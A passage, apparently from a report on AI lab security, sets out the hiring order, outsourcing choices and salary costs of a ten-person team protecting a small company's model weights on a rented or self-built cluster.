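| 10 | Lead for staff checks, suppliers and audits | Lead for staff checks, suppliers and audits |

On the rented cluster, the second and third hires close the easiest routes to the weights: open dashboards, permanent keys and accounts with too much access. The fourth comes early because the company needs an investigator in place before the first serious alarm. The tenth job can wait longest, but the head of security has to negotiate the cloud provider's contract well before then.

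Two responders can't watch a system around the clock, because covering all 168 hours in a week takes at least five people once holidays and illness are included. The company can pay an outside firm to watch for alarms at night, provided the firm sees only the alarms and an on-call employee can cut the connection. It should also hire outside specialists for red teaming, formal verification and the design of any new encryption, since a company this size doesn't have enough work in any of these to keep a full-time specialist busy.

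If the company builds its own cluster, it has to do much of what the provider did, so it hires the hardware engineer, the facility specialist and the network engineer before the second cluster engineer, the machine-learning engineer and the second responder. The last three become hires 11 to 13, and until they arrive, the protection of training data and the night cover will be weaker than on the rented cluster.

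The hiring order changes too, because the hardware and facility specialists have to start before the company orders chips or approves the building plans, perhaps two years before the first training run. If the company can't fill the hardware job within six months, it should extend its rental or pay a specialist firm before it signs any contracts. A company that designs its own chips needs still more people. OpenAI, for example, has advertised for an engineer to take charge of security for its own AI hardware.

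Cost may determine whether a small company can hire a security team. Ten people paid an average of $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year before equity and benefits. At the Olmo team's price of $2 per chip-hour, 1,024 accelerators cost about $18 million a year, so the security salaries would add 22 per cent. The same salaries would add about 0.2 per cent to the cost of 100,000 accelerators, although a cluster that large would need a bigger team.

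A company with 1,024 accelerators probably can't match the leading developers' pay for all ten people. It could save its highest offers for the head of security and the first cluster engineer, retrain its own staff for the supply chain and serving jobs, and recruit a responder from one of the many companies cutting those jobs. If it ran its own cluster, it would also have to make a top offer to the hardware engineer, who would have only 128 servers to look after.
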